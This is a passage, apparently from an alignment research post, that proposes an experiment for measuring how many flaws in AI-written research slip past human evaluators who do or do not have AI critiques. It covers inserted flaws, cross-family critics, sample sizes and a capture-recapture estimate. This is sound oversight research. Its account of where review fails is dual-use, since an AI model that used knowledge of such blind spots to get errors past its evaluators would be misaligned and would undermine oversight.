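To measure *U*, researchers would have to give evaluators work with flaws that the organizers know about and the evaluators don't. The blog post *Agenda Reflection: Testing Automated Alignment* describes an earlier proposal to give AI safety researchers faulty research and see whether they noticed the flaws. Its author now thinks that specific experiment mostly wouldn't work, but a similar one might.

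The tasks need answers that somebody can establish. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and research that people completed after the models' training data ends. A test built on such tasks could run as follows:

1. Each generation of author model carries out the same research tasks. Experts who know the real outcomes, and have all the code and logs, search the reports for flaws and grade their severity.
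2. The organizers add the same set of inserted flaws to copies of every generation's reports. If evaluators keep finding these while missing more of the natural ones, the authors' own errors have become harder to detect.
3. Each generation of critic reviews every author model's reports, including some without serious flaws. At least one critic comes from another model family.
4. The organizers randomly assign evaluators to work with or without critiques. Both groups get the same amount of time, and nobody learns which model wrote a report.
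5. The organizers count the natural flaws that each group misses to estimate *U*. They separately count missed inserted flaws and false critiques that evaluators accept.

With three generations, step 3 gives nine author-critic pairs. Comparing critics on the same author's work shows how much the critics have improved, while comparing authors under the same critic shows how much harder their errors have become to find. The same-generation pairs show whether review is keeping up in practice, and comparing the two groups of evaluators shows how much of that result is due to the critic.

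The test would have to be fairly large. If evaluators find or miss each flaw independently, a test with about 25 known flaws in each group would usually detect a fall in recall from 80% to 40%. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take nearly 300 in each group.

The experts in step 1 will also miss some flaws, which would make *U* look too low. Two teams working separately could estimate how many flaws were missed. If one team finds 30 flaws, the other finds 24, and 18 of the flaws are common to both, the estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. The teams have found 36 different flaws between them, so about four remain. This assumes that the teams' errors are independent. If both tend to overlook the same kinds of flaw, the true number will be higher. The teams should therefore differ in training and methods, and shouldn't rely on the same AI model.

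Part of the test should cover whole collections of reports, because reviewing reports one at a time can't detect an assumption that they all share. The organizers could give evaluators ten otherwise sound reports that all depend on the same doubtful assumption and ask for the probability that the overall conclusion is true. Repeating this with many collections whose conclusions can be checked would show whether critiques make evaluators' confidence more accurate or merely higher.
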